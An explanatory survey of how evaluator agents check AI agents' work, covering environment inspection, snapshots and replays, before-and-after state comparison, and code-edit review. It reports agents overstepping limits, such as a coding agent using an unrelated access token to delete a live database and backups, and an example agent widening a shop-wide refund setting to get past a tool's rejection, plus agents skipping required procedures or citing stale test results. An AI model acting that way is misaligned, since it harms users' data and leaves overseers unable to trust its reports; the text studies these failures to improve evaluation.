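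Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *VeriCUA* that a failed run can look successful when edits are left unsaved or operations fail without a visible warning. For some tasks, *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate screen interfaces, counts a change only after the agent has pressed a button such as "Apply" or "Save". *OpenComputer* (2026) notes that many conditions for success lie in an application's internal data and never appear in a screenshot.

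An evaluator agent can look for this evidence in the environment itself. Suppose the company in the example also copies its prices into a database for a booking website. Each tool then answers a different question:

| Tool | What the evaluator could find out | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| File reading | The price in the saved spreadsheet | Edits that are only on the screen |
| Shell (a command line) | When the file last changed, and whether other copies exist | How the spreadsheet looks |
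| Database query | The price the booking system uses | Whether the website displays it |
| Browser | The price a customer sees | Where that price comes from |
| Screenshot | The cell, its formatting and any warning | Whether the agent saved the file |
| Accessibility tree | The exact text and position of each element on the screen | Pictures, and much of the layout |

### Looking at the screen and reading stored data

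Sun and colleagues built an evaluator agent called VeriCUA that can use most of these sources. In one case, a user wanted a single video, but the agent recorded three clips. A judge that saw the final screenshot passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage. To count new files, an evaluator also needs to know what was there before the run. In another case, an agent correctly queued songs in a music app, but the screenshot judge failed the run. The order of the songs appeared only in the app's playback database.

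The researchers also tested VeriCUA on Android phones, with and without access to stored data. When it could look only at the screen, it reached a verdict on 45% of runs and abstained on the rest. When it could also read files and databases, it reached a verdict on 82%, and the share of successful runs that it confirmed rose from 58% to 88%. With or without that access, it wrongly passed three of the 41 failed runs.

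Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, seem at first to have found the opposite. Their evaluator can open old screenshots, run shell commands and Python code, and operate the computer's interface. On desktop tasks by a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent, they removed some of these tools and measured how often the evaluator agreed with the benchmark's own scripts:

| Tools available | Agreement |
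|---|---|
| All | 83.1% |
| No shell or Python | 82.0% |
| No old screenshots | 80.5% |
| No use of the interface | 79.4% |
| Only old screenshots | 78.5% |

This evaluator did only about one percentage point worse without the shell and Python, probably because it could still click through menus and open files, while VeriCUA can look at the current screen but not click on anything. An evaluator that can reopen the spreadsheet through the interface has less need for a command that reads it. Without the shell and Python, the evaluator did need more steps, and it looked at about 19 screenshots per run instead of 12.

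Accessibility trees helped VeriCUA decide more runs but did not improve its accuracy. On recorded web tasks, adding the trees to screenshots raised the share of runs it could decide from 33% to 75%, while accuracy stayed at 80.0%. When it could not decide, it used the verdict the model had given before exploring. With the trees alone, it decided 85% of runs, but accuracy fell to 76.7%.

An evaluator with access to the machine can still believe the agent's account. Sun and colleagues therefore let the evaluator use the agent's closing message to decide where to look, but not as proof that a requirement is met. *StateAct* (2026) withholds the agent's messages altogether and gives its checker only the user's instruction and access to the machine. The checker must find the file or database that the user asked the agent to change, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a separate file the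 agent created.

### Live machines, snapshots and replays

The evaluator can inspect the end state only if the developer preserves or recreates it. The developer can leave the agent's machine running, save a snapshot and restore it later, or replay the agent's recorded actions on a fresh machine.

Giving the evaluator a live machine is the simplest option, but the evaluator can then alter the evidence. In the spreadsheet example, an evaluator that clicks "Save" while exploring would write 45 to the file, read the file, and pass the run. VeriCUA therefore limits the evaluator to a fixed list of read-only commands. Its software rejects arguments that could hide other commands, and compares the data before and after each check. Even reading the clipboard disturbs the screen, so VeriCUA does that last.

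Cui and colleagues use the same idea to run several evaluations one after another on a single machine. They found that restoring snapshots took a lot of time and storage, and that replayed actions could go differently from the original run. Their restriction on the evaluator is looser than VeriCUA's because it relies on prompt instructions and a second language model that checks the evaluator's proposed actions.

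A snapshot lets several evaluators start from the same state, but it may not capture all of that state. A disk snapshot preserves the spreadsheet file with its price of 40, but not the open program with the unsaved 45. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a related problem. If a developer restores the files but leaves a program running, the program's memory may still hold contents that are no longer on the disk. *Planarian* (2026) therefore saves the running programs along with the files. E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated cloud machines, also saves both and can start several copies from one snapshot.

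*Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that such snapshots don't cover outside services or lasting effects on them. If the agent has sent an email or charged a credit card, restoring the machine doesn't undo that, and the snapshot doesn't contain the bank's record of the payment.

Two copies of one snapshot can also behave differently once they start running. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) tested this in a simulated environment where tools failed at random. The researchers restored 24 saved states five times each and continued every copy with the same fixed rules. The copies differed in 17 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 22 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots hadn't included the environment's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving it removed all the differences. This problem could affect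 an evaluator that runs the agent's program, but not one that only reads files.

Replay needs only the recorded actions and the original starting state, not a snapshot. But repeating the whole run can be slow, and small differences can change the result. Suppose the agent in the spreadsheet example did save its work by clicking a button. During the replay, a feedback pop-up covers that button. The recorded click lands on the pop-up, the file stays unsaved, and the evaluator rejects a good run. Replaying a refund could be worse, since a payment service that isn't simulated might send the money twice.

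Speed also matters when there are many runs to check. According to *DeltaBox*, saving a file system typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, and saving a small virtual machine takes 200 milliseconds to 2 seconds. Sun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to restore an Android phone, much less than the evaluation itself, which took about 100 seconds.

### Cognition's Grafana dashboard

Cognition's *A review of OpenAI's o1 and how we evaluate coding agents* (2024) describes how the company tests its own coding agent, Devin, and gives a detailed example of an evaluator with tools. In the example task, a user gives Devin the web address of a data feed and asks for a dashboard that charts the data. The user mentions Prometheus, which collects and stores measurements, and Grafana, which displays them. Devin has to install the software on a Linux machine, connect it to the feed and make the dashboard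 available to the user. A simulated user also asks for a particular password.

The evaluator agent has access to the same kinds of tools as Devin: a browser, a shell and a code editor. It first opens the dashboard in the browser and checks what the user would see:

- the requested password works, and the dashboard loads with more than five graphs;
- there is a line graph of the average queue time;
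- a gauge of total GPU power shows a number within 10% of 170 kilowatts.

A dashboard could pass all three checks without collecting any data, for example if the agent had typed in plausible numbers. So the evaluator also uses the shell to check that Prometheus is running, read its logs to confirm that it is collecting measurements in real time, and find the configuration file to see whether it specifies the right feed.

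A fixed script would have trouble with the shell checks. Here is an invented one:

```bash
systemctl is-active prometheus
grep "grafana-dashboard-metrics" /etc/prometheus/prometheus.yml
```

The first line checks whether Prometheus is running as an ordinary system service, and the second checks for the feed in the usual configuration file. If Devin ran Prometheus in a Docker container instead, both checks could fail even if the dashboard worked. Someone could add commands for Docker and for Kubernetes, another system for running containers, but they would have to anticipate each setup. Cognition's evaluator gets a hint to try the system service and Docker first, and can look elsewhere if it finds nothing.

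The evaluator combines the criteria into a score between 0 and 1. Cognition averages the score over several attempts by Devin and several evaluations. To test its evaluators, it measures their precision and recall on runs with known results, and people review the evidence, such as a screenshot of the dashboard. Cognition hasn't published figures from these tests, so the example shows how such an evaluation works but not how accurate it is.

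Cognition's check for Prometheus is also debatable. Cognition includes it because it considers some other ways of getting data into Grafana incorrect, but the user wrote only "You maybe use Prometheus". An agent that supplied live data another way could give this user a working dashboard and still lose points.

### Scripts that reject good work or look in the wrong place

Other studies have measured how often scripts make such mistakes. Cui and colleagues had two people recheck the runs that OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, had marked as failures. For one agent, they agreed that 34 of these runs, roughly a fifth, had succeeded. One task was to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only a few other versions of the name, including "Mount Hua.jpg". In another task, the agent changed the browser's language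 with a shell command, but the script accepted only a change made through the menus.

Having a language model write a new script for each task doesn't solve the problem. Sun and colleagues compared this approach with VeriCUA and with a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. All three used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash:

| | Judge with final screenshot | Generated script | VeriCUA |
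|---|---|---|---|
| Android: accuracy | 78.4% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
| Android: failed runs passed | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| Desktop: accuracy | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| Desktop: failed runs passed | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| Scientific software: accuracy | 71.6% | 76.9% | 86.4% |
| Scientific software: failed runs passed | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

The generated scripts had full access to the machine, but the model wrote them without first exploring the application, so they sometimes looked for data in the wrong place. VeriCUA explores the application before choosing its checks.

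VeriCUA is also more cautious, abstaining on 18% to 30% of runs. The table counts each abstention as a "fail", which helps keep its false acceptances low but leads to false rejections. On scientific software, it confirmed 60.0% of the successful runs, while the generated scripts confirmed 72.5%. The desktop figures probably understate its accuracy, because the researchers attribute about 18 of its 28 apparent false acceptances there to mistakes in OSWorld's own scripts.

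### The same model with and without tools

AJ-Bench, the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, tests more directly whether tools make a difference. It contains 155 tasks and 516 runs in three domains:

- **Search:** the agent answers a question from the web, and the evaluator can open web pages to check the answer.
- **Data systems:** the agent changes files or a Postgres database, and the evaluator can inspect the result.
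- **Screen interfaces:** the agent edits slides, text documents or spreadsheets, and the evaluator can operate the same program.

For the second and third domains, the researchers restored the end state by replaying the agent's actions. They removed office tasks with unstable screens, such as those with feedback pop-ups, and kept only tasks that reached the same end state each time. The results therefore don't show how well an evaluator performs when a replay goes wrong.

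Shi and colleagues gave two models the same runs with and without tools. The scores are F1 for recognizing successful work, averaged over three attempts:

| Type of task (number of runs) | GPT-5 mini: no tools | GPT-5 mini: tools | DeepSeek V3.2: no tools | DeepSeek V3.2: tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad search (27) | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep search (156) | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
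| Files (129) | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Postgres (100) | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Slides (42) | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Text documents (24) | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Spreadsheets (38) | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Both models gained about 13 points on average, but GPT-5 mini gained 31.2 points on slides and only 1.8 on Postgres. The average gives all seven task types equal weight, even though there are nearly four times as many deep-search runs as slide runs. If every run counted equally, GPT-5 mini's gain would be about 9.5 points, and DeepSeek's would be slightly larger than reported.

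Part of the gain on slides probably comes from how little the judge without tools could see. In the published example, the task is to move a picture to the right side of a slide, and the record is a list of clicks and drags with screen coordinates. The evaluator agent could open the presentation and find the picture to the right of the slide's center. It could also view the screen contents that the replay had stored for earlier steps, and used them to confirm that the picture had started on the left. A judge without tools might have done much better with those screen contents in its packet, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of a live environment. (The evaluator in this example also never checked whether the agent had saved the presentation, although the instruction didn't ask for that.)

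Although the gain on Postgres was small, tools made wrong passes noticeably less common. With tools, GPT-5 mini wrongly passed 35% of the failed database runs, down from 46% without them, but it wrongly rejected slightly more of the successful ones. DeepSeek still passed 57% of the failed runs with tools, down from 70%. The published error rates imply that 47 of the 100 database runs succeeded, so an evaluator that passed every run would have an F1 of about 64, not far below DeepSeek's 72.7.

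On slide tasks, the tools mainly prevented false rejections. GPT-5 mini rejected 67% of the successful runs without tools and 29% with them, while it passed about 15% of the failed runs in both cases. In deep search, tools reduced DeepSeek's false rejections from 49% to 17% but raised its false acceptances from 21% to 36%. Someone who uses DeepSeek's verdicts to choose training examples might prefer the version without tools, because it accepts fewer failed runs.

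Shi and colleagues write that their evaluator agents consistently beat the best judges without tools, but their results support this for DeepSeek and not for GPT-5 mini. With tools, DeepSeek scored 77.3 and GPT-5 mini scored 72.4, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without them. Tools also lowered some individual scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks. GPT-5 mini's fell from 60.8 to 51.1 on broad search when the researchers used ReAct, a different agent program that makes the model write out its reasoning before each action.

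### More thinking, more turns and more kinds of input

More reasoning didn't reliably improve the evaluator agents. GPT-5 mini's average rose from 72.4 at low effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without its reasoning mode and 77.1 with it.

Allowing more turns helped more consistently. Shi and colleagues limited how many times DeepSeek could interact with the environment, and as they raised the limit, its scores rose on every type of task they tested, with the largest gains when the limit was low. Slides and text documents benefited most from further turns, perhaps because the evaluator has to move through several pages to see the whole result.

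The researchers gave two models accessibility trees, screenshots, or both, and the best input varied by task. For slides, the tree alone did about as well as both together. Screenshots alone worked best for text documents, and the combination worked best for spreadsheets. These differences come from groups of only 24 to 42 runs, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

### Wrong verdicts despite access

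An evaluator can open the right file and still give the wrong verdict. Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's mistakes by cause. On file tasks with the reasoning mode off, about 56% of the mistakes came from misreading what a tool returned, about 37% from reasoning wrongly from the right evidence, and only about 7% from skipping a needed tool or using the wrong one. The proportions vary by type of task, but missing or wrong tool calls account for at most about 27% of the mistakes.

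In one case, an agent had to find a particular math paper and rename it `answer.html`. The agent read 51 papers but renamed none. The evaluator searched for `answer.html`, didn't find it, and wrote that the agent had not created the required file, but the recorded verdict was "pass". Shi and colleagues suspect that the evaluator ran out of tokens before giving its final verdict, or that the program that extracts verdicts read an earlier part of the output. Another tool wouldn't have prevented this error. A developer could catch it by treating a missing final verdict as an error and comparing recorded verdicts with the written explanations.

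In another case, the agent had to fix a bug in a file from VoteNet, a program that detects objects in 3D scans. One layer of the neural network was set to take 256 input values instead of 512. The agent left that layer unchanged and added an unrelated line elsewhere. The evaluator read the whole file, including the faulty line, but spent much of its effort on the data that the new line affected and never checked the layer's size. Running the program on a small example might have exposed the fault without the evaluator having to work out what to look for.

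A third case depends on how one reads the instruction to move all files with duplicate content to a separate folder. The agent moved only one file from each of seven pairs. The evaluator found all seven pairs and considered whether both copies should have been moved, but decided that the agent's reading was defensible. The benchmark's script required both copies to be moved. Shi and colleagues count the evaluator's decision as faulty reasoning, though a clearer instruction might have prevented the disagreement.

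Tools also don't protect an evaluator from suggestions about what it will find. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) added a misleading hint to the evaluator's input, as if an earlier screening had judged the run, though the hint had no bearing on the right answer. It tested hints that the run had succeeded and hints that it had failed, on three parts of AJ-Bench and two coding benchmarks. Even with access to the environment, no model was immune to the hints on any of these datasets.

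### When the evidence is already in the text

Tools matter less when the evaluator can find the answer in the text it already has. You and colleagues compared five evaluators that carry out explicit checks with three language models trained to reason about which of two answers is better. They used three benchmarks of paired answers to questions in areas such as math, code and general knowledge:

| Evaluator | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
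|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Three reasoning models (range) | 80.1–86.0 | 70.4–73.9 | 64.6–67.7 |

TIR-Judge, which runs code to check answers, had the highest score on two benchmarks and came close to the highest on the third. The other four evaluators scored below all three reasoning models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. You et al. conclude that evaluators of this kind don't consistently have an advantage.

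The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the evaluators use different underlying models and some of the scores come from the original papers. Multi-Agent Verification also belongs to the group only under the survey's broad definition, since it combines the opinions of several models that each check a different aspect. According to the survey, such benchmarks only partly measure how well an evaluator gathers evidence. If both answers to a math problem are in the prompt, a strong model can often find the mistake by working through the steps, but it can't tell from the agent's messages alone whether a spreadsheet on another machine contains 40 or 45.

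The experiments by Sun and colleagues support the same conclusion. They also tested VeriCUA on 1,019 recorded runs, where it could search the old screenshots and actions but had no machine to inspect. It was right on 87.2% of them, and a judge that read the recording in a single call to the same model was right on 87.0%. On the 284 hardest runs, searching the recording raised accuracy from 57.0% to 70.4%. Much of that gain came from a better balance between accepting failed runs and rejecting successful ones, on a set with more failures than successes. When successes and failures counted equally, accuracy rose only about 3 points, from 65.2% to 68.3%.

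VeriCUA used about 345,000 to 378,000 tokens for each of these recordings. On the live Android phones, where it could query files and databases directly, it used about 39,000.

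## Showing the evaluator side effects and later consequences

An evaluator with full access to a database can still check too little of it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The agent sends the right command, the database reports success, and the evaluator opens the invoice and finds the status "paid". But a trigger, a rule that the database runs automatically when a record changes, has also inserted a notification that nobody approved, and the evaluator can miss it by rereading only the invoice.

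Agents also do damage directly. In April 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS had a problem with its credentials while working on a test version of a system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The hosting provider later recovered the data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes this incident and reports tests of six small open-weight models as agents on nine database systems. With default settings, 392 trials permanently lost rows that the researchers had marked as protected. In 215 of these, the only protected rows lost were in a backup copy of the orders table. An evaluator that checked only the live orders would have missed those losses.

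Side effects may be much rarer on simple tasks. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested agents on business software, checking that the requested state existed but not that everything else had stayed the same. It separately audited every request that could change data and found few unintended ones. The audit covered requests, not the resulting state, so it could have missed changes that a request triggered automatically. When side effects are rare, most of an evaluator's warnings can be false alarms, as they were for one judge in AgentRewardBench.

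### Immediate and delayed effects

An immediate side effect, such as the extra notification or the deleted backup, already exists when the agent stops. A delayed effect appears only after a later event, such as a scheduled program running or another user making a request. In the login fix, the agent changed `check_password` immediately, but the lockout happened only when an invited user followed the link.

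A record of the end state may contain the cause of a delayed effect, even though the effect hasn't happened yet. For example, many databases can delete data automatically after a set time. If an agent shortens that time from a year to a day, the setting changes at once, but the data disappears only when the database next applies it. Kaya and colleagues therefore recorded these retention settings along with the data, user permissions and other configuration. An evaluator that compares only the data could miss the problem until the deletion begins.

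### Comparing the state before and after

To find immediate side effects, a developer can compare the whole recorded state instead of looking up the requested result:

1. Record the state before the agent starts.
2. Record it again when the agent stops.
3. List everything that differs.
4. Look for required changes that are missing from the list.
5. Look for changes on the list that the task neither required nor permitted.

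Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use this method to grade agents on 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Let S₀ be the state before the run and S₁ the state after it. Each record has an identifier, so a program can sort the differences into three groups:

```
added    = records in S₁ whose identifier is not in S₀
deleted  = records in S₀ whose identifier is not in S₁
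modified = records in both whose contents differ

D = added ∪ deleted ∪ modified
```

The sign ∪ joins sets together, so D contains all the changes. For a modified record, it lists each field that differs. Let R be the changes that the task requires and P the other changes that it permits. The backslash means "without":

```
missing     = R \ D
unpermitted = D \ (R ∪ P)
```

The run passes only if both sets are empty.

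In an invented example, a customer's lamp arrived broken, and a manager has approved a 120-euro refund for order A17, although the shop's 30-day return period is over. The agent must issue the refund, mark the order as refunded and close support ticket T5. It may also add a note to the order. The payment tool rejects late refunds, so the agent extends the return period for the whole shop. It also deletes a voucher by mistake and leaves the ticket open.

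| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Order A17: status | paid | refunded |
| Order A17: last updated | 2 May | 14 June |
| Refund for A17 | none | 120 euros |
| Note on A17 | none | "Lamp arrived broken" |
| Ticket T5: status | open | open |
| Voucher V3 | 10 euros | deleted |
| Shop setting: return period | 30 days | 60 days |

The sets are:

```
R = { A17 status: paid → refunded,
      add refund: A17, 120 euros,
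      T5 status: open → closed }

P = { A17 last updated: any date,
      add note: A17, any text }

D = { A17 status: paid → refunded,
      A17 last updated: 2 May → 14 June,
      add refund: A17, 120 euros,
      add note: A17, "Lamp arrived broken",
      delete voucher: V3,
      return period: 30 → 60 days }

R \ D       = { T5 status: open → closed }

D \ (R ∪ P) = { delete voucher: V3,
                return period: 30 → 60 days }
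```

An evaluator that looked up the refund would have passed this run. The comparison finds one missing change and two unpermitted ones.

The refund's identifier doesn't appear in R because the payment system creates it during the run. But if the agent refunds the customer twice, the two refunds look identical without their identifiers, and a set counts identical items only once. Agent-Diff's checks therefore also state how many matching records to expect. *AgentSkiller* (2026) deals with random identifiers by comparing the agent's changes with those of a reference run, instead of comparing the two final databases.

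Benchmarks differ in how strictly they treat extra changes. In Agent-Diff, every change must match a requirement or affect only fields that the task excludes from grading. Any other change reduces the task's score to zero, even if the agent did everything it was asked to do. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) compares the final state with a correct one in all 507 of its business cases, and rejects runs with duplicate support tickets or changes to unrelated records. AgentSkiller requires the changes made in the reference run but allows additional valid operations.

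### Recording the state at the right moment

The second recording has to capture the state the agent left behind, before the grading software changes it. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) studies a failure of this kind with τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. To work out the expected result, τ-bench resets the database and runs the reference solution in it, but never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because τ-bench first records a hash of the agent's database. But Chen's software scored each run again after the session had ended, when the database contained the reference solution's result instead of the agent's.

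The database was correct in 4,194 of 4,320 runs by this faulty measure. When Chen replayed the agents' tool calls on a clean database, the number fell to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual agents lost 24 to 34 percentage points, and a different agent ranked first.

Some grading software deliberately changes the state an agent leaves behind. After an agent stops, the software in *OpenComputer* tries to save the open file in applications where saving matters. An agent that typed the right room price but forgot to save the spreadsheet could pass. That is reasonable if the test is about editing, but not if the user needs a saved file.

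Developers can test a comparison by deliberately damaging the state and checking whether the comparison detects the damage. This can reveal a table or setting that the comparison leaves out. Before their experiment, Kaya and colleagues introduced known damage into each database system and confirmed that their software detected it.

### Giving the list of changes to a judge

A fixed comparison needs a complete list of permitted changes, which is hard to write for open-ended tasks. A developer can instead put the agent's changes in the packet and let a judge decide which are acceptable. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that work from images and use 511 tools in a simulated set of phone apps. For instance, an agent might have to read product photos and put the right items in a shopping cart.

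The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, receives the criteria for success, the conversation, the tool calls with their results, the relevant images and a section called "Database Changes". The prompt describes these changes as the ground truth. It tells the judge to rely on them, the tool results and the images, and not to believe the agent's own claims of success. The judge then gives a pass or fail on five criteria:

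- the agent performed the main action;
- it followed every specific detail of the request;
- it used its tools validly;
- it caused no side effects;
- its information was correct.

A run must pass all five criteria. The side-effect criterion covers extra database writes, wrong recipients and forbidden tool calls, but it allows some unavoidable changes. For example, if an app requires an email address for every new contact and the user hasn't given one, the agent may enter a placeholder. A fixed comparison would reject that placeholder unless someone had permitted it in advance.

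Ma and colleagues tested the judge on 100 trajectories, 20 from each of five agent setups. Three experts labeled every run without seeing the judge's verdict. They had the same instructions, success criteria and database changes as the judge, so that any disagreement would come from how they judged the evidence and not from having different evidence. Any two of them agreed on about 89% of the runs. The majority label gave these results:

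| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass the run | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Experts fail the run | 2 | 54 | 56 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 86 of the 100 runs. It wrongly passed only 2 runs but wrongly failed 12, so it underestimated how often the agents succeeded. The kind of mistake depended on the model used as the judge. Qwen 3.5 agreed with the experts on 87 runs but wrongly passed 10 of the 56 bad ones, while GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 18 of the 44 good ones.

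This study doesn't show how much the list of changes helped, because Ma and colleagues didn't test the judge without it. The experts also gave one verdict per run, so the 86% doesn't measure how well the judge detects side effects. Because the experts and the judge had the same evidence, they could all have missed an effect that wasn't in it.

MM-ToolSandBox also has a programmatic score, which uses F1 to measure how closely the actual changes match the expected ones. This score gives partial credit, which can hide side effects. Suppose a user asks for four calendar events and the agent creates those four and one more. Precision is 4/5, recall is 4/4, and F1 is 0.89, a high score despite the extra event. The score does drop to zero if the agent changes a table that the task shouldn't affect. The judge failed 52% of the GPT-5.4 runs that scored at least 0.8, including 32 runs that failed the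 side-effect criterion. For Claude 4.5 Opus, the figures were 48% and 22 runs. Other criteria, such as incorrect information, accounted for more of these failures.

### Exact values or screenshots

When a developer can state exactly what the result should be, a program that reads the application's data can be more accurate than a judge that looks at screenshots. OpenComputer tested this on 120 completed desktop tasks by comparing the verdicts of programmatic checks and a language model judge with those of human annotators. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to decide which steps mattered, then examined the screenshots of those steps, and could request more.

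| | Programmatic checks | Judge with screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the annotators on the task | 113 of 120 | 95 of 120 |
| Same verdict on individual criteria | 97.3% | 92.2% |

The gap is wider for whole tasks because a mistake on one criterion can change the verdict, and tasks in this benchmark average about seven criteria.

In one run, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighboring spreadsheet cells. It typed both words into the first cell, but the text spilled over the second, so the screenshot looked almost right. A program that reads the file would find "alpha beta" in the first cell and nothing in the second. In another run, the terminal had printed an error and the expected output file was missing. A screenshot shows only part of a long terminal log, but a program can read the whole log and check whether the file exists. Models also misread images when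 they act as agents. Ma and colleagues attribute about half of four strong models' failed runs to wrong information taken from images.

The comparison somewhat favors programs, because OpenComputer's benchmark contains only tasks that code can fully check. OpenComputer set aside 17 tasks with requirements that code couldn't reliably verify, such as whether an arrow in a diagram appears to connect two particular boxes.

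Writing the checks is also a lot of work. OpenComputer has an average of 17.7 inspection commands for each of its 33 applications. An AI agent writes these commands and tests them on the real application, with cases that should pass and cases that should fail. Some mistakes still remain. The researchers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checks' verdicts with those of a language model. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the checks were at fault in 76 of these. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76 within three attempts.

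One mistake in the programmatic checks involved darktable, a photo editor. The agent had correctly tagged three photos, but the checks looked for tags in `library.db`, and the current version of darktable stores them in `data.db`. As a result, the checks failed the agent on four requirements it had met. Before the repairs, the checks agreed with the annotators on about 85% of the 120 tasks, not far above the judge's 79%. The repairs raised agreement to about 94%, so much of the advantage over screenshots came from debugging the checks.

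Most of these checks also test only for the requested result. Some count items as well. For example, one task asks for four recipe notes and an index note, and a check confirms that the collection contains exactly five notes. That check would detect a sixth note but not a changed setting elsewhere in the application.

### What the list of changes leaves out

A list of changes doesn't show how much each one matters. A new "last updated" date is usually harmless, and a grader that doesn't ignore it will reject good runs. But a grader shouldn't ignore all dates if the task involves a delivery date. The same deletion can also be permanent in one system and reversible in another. In the default setup of Apache Cassandra, agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials, but Kaya and colleagues could recover every row from snapshots the database had saved automatically. Their scoring also counted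 an orders table as lost when an agent had renamed it. Every row was intact, although a program that looked for the old name wouldn't have found the table.

Comparing recordings from before and after the agent's work doesn't reveal temporary changes. If the agent in the refund example had extended the return period, issued the refund and then restored the 30 days, the setting would be the same in both recordings. During those few minutes, another customer could have received a refund that the shop didn't owe. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the net changes found by such a comparison from a log of individual writes, which would show both changes to the setting.

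The comparison also covers only the systems someone chose to record. Pysklo and colleagues left internal effects such as notifications out of their copies of Slack and the other services, because the agent can't see them. This is reasonable for testing whether an agent can use the service, but the comparison could miss hundreds of unwanted notifications that a run would have sent. Zhang and colleagues require a declared boundary for what the comparison observes, and classify the outcome as "indeterminate" if they can't establish that they have seen every change within it.

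To show the evaluator delayed effects, someone also has to run the programs that the agent's changes could affect later. In the refund example, suppose a program approves refund requests every night. With the longer return period, it will pay customers whose requests are up to 60 days old. A developer could make two copies of the database, one with all of the agent's changes and one with only the required and permitted ones, run the nightly program on both, and compare the results. This separates the effects of the agent's other changes from the many legitimate changes the program makes itself. The developer still has to know which programs to run and how long to wait. An evaluator agent could help by searching for programs that read the changed setting, just as it could search for callers of `check_password`.

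Finally, an agent can reach the right end state without following the required procedure. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) notes that outcome-based benchmarks give the same score to an agent that bypasses authorization as to one that follows every required step. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found many rule violations. In 11 cases, agents did arithmetic themselves although the rules required a calculator tool. In one, the agent correctly added $248 and $259, so the violation didn't affect the customer. An evaluator needs the trajectory and the required procedure, as well as the list of changes, to catch violations like these or the skipped eligibility checks at Mohammadi's refund desk.

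## What an evaluator needs to judge a code edit

For a code edit, the diff does the same job as a list of changed database records. It shows what the agent changed but not whether the change was right, so the evaluator has to compare it with other material. These are the main kinds, with the login fix as the example:

| Material | Question it answers | In the login fix |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | What should the edit achieve? | The login page must refuse an empty password |
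| The diff | What did the agent change? | Two new lines in `check_password` |
| Surrounding code and callers | What else depends on the changed code? | The invitation page passes an empty password |
| Project conventions | Does the edit fit the project? | Whether the project has a standard way to reject bad input |
| Build and test output | Does the program build, and how does it behave? | The login tests pass |
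| The agent's own tests | What did the agent check? | Whether any test submits an empty password |
| A reference patch | What did a known good solution do? | The maintainer put the check in the login page instead |

Requests often describe a problem without explaining its cause. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13,530 sessions in which a commercial coding assistant changed developers' code. About 53% of the sessions opened with a clear description of the problem but no suggested cause, and another 23% with a vague description and no suggested cause. In about 3%, the developer suggested a mistaken cause. An evaluator should therefore check whether the problem is gone, not whether the agent acted on the cause the user suggested. It also needs to see any later messages in which the user added or changed a requirement.

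By default, a diff includes only three unchanged lines on each side of an edit. Callers of the edited code don't appear unless the agent edited them too, so the evaluator needs to see them along with the diff.

The surrounding code may also contain a second copy of the bug. Suppose administrators have a separate login page whose password check also accepts an empty string. The benchmark in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has "thoroughness" criteria for such cases, on the view that an agent should find the second copy even if the user mentions only the first.

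Some project conventions are written down, for example in an `AGENTS.md` file that tells coding agents how to work in the repository. Others are visible only in neighboring code. An evaluator that sees neither the written guidelines nor the neighboring code will probably miss many of the quality problems that made maintainers reject patches in METR's study.

Test output is useful only if the evaluator knows which commands produced it and which version of the code they ran on. An agent may run the tests, edit the code again, and then cite the earlier result. If the agent wrote the tests, the evaluator also needs to see the test code, because a passing test may check something irrelevant.

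A reference patch can reveal requirements that the request leaves out, but it is only one possible solution. In the table, the maintainer fixed the login page and did not change `check_password`. An agent could instead keep the check in `check_password` and add an option that lets the invitation page skip it. Both solutions work, but an evaluator that looks for similar lines may fail the agent's version. It is safer to have the evaluator work out what behavior the reference patch produces and check the agent's edit for it.

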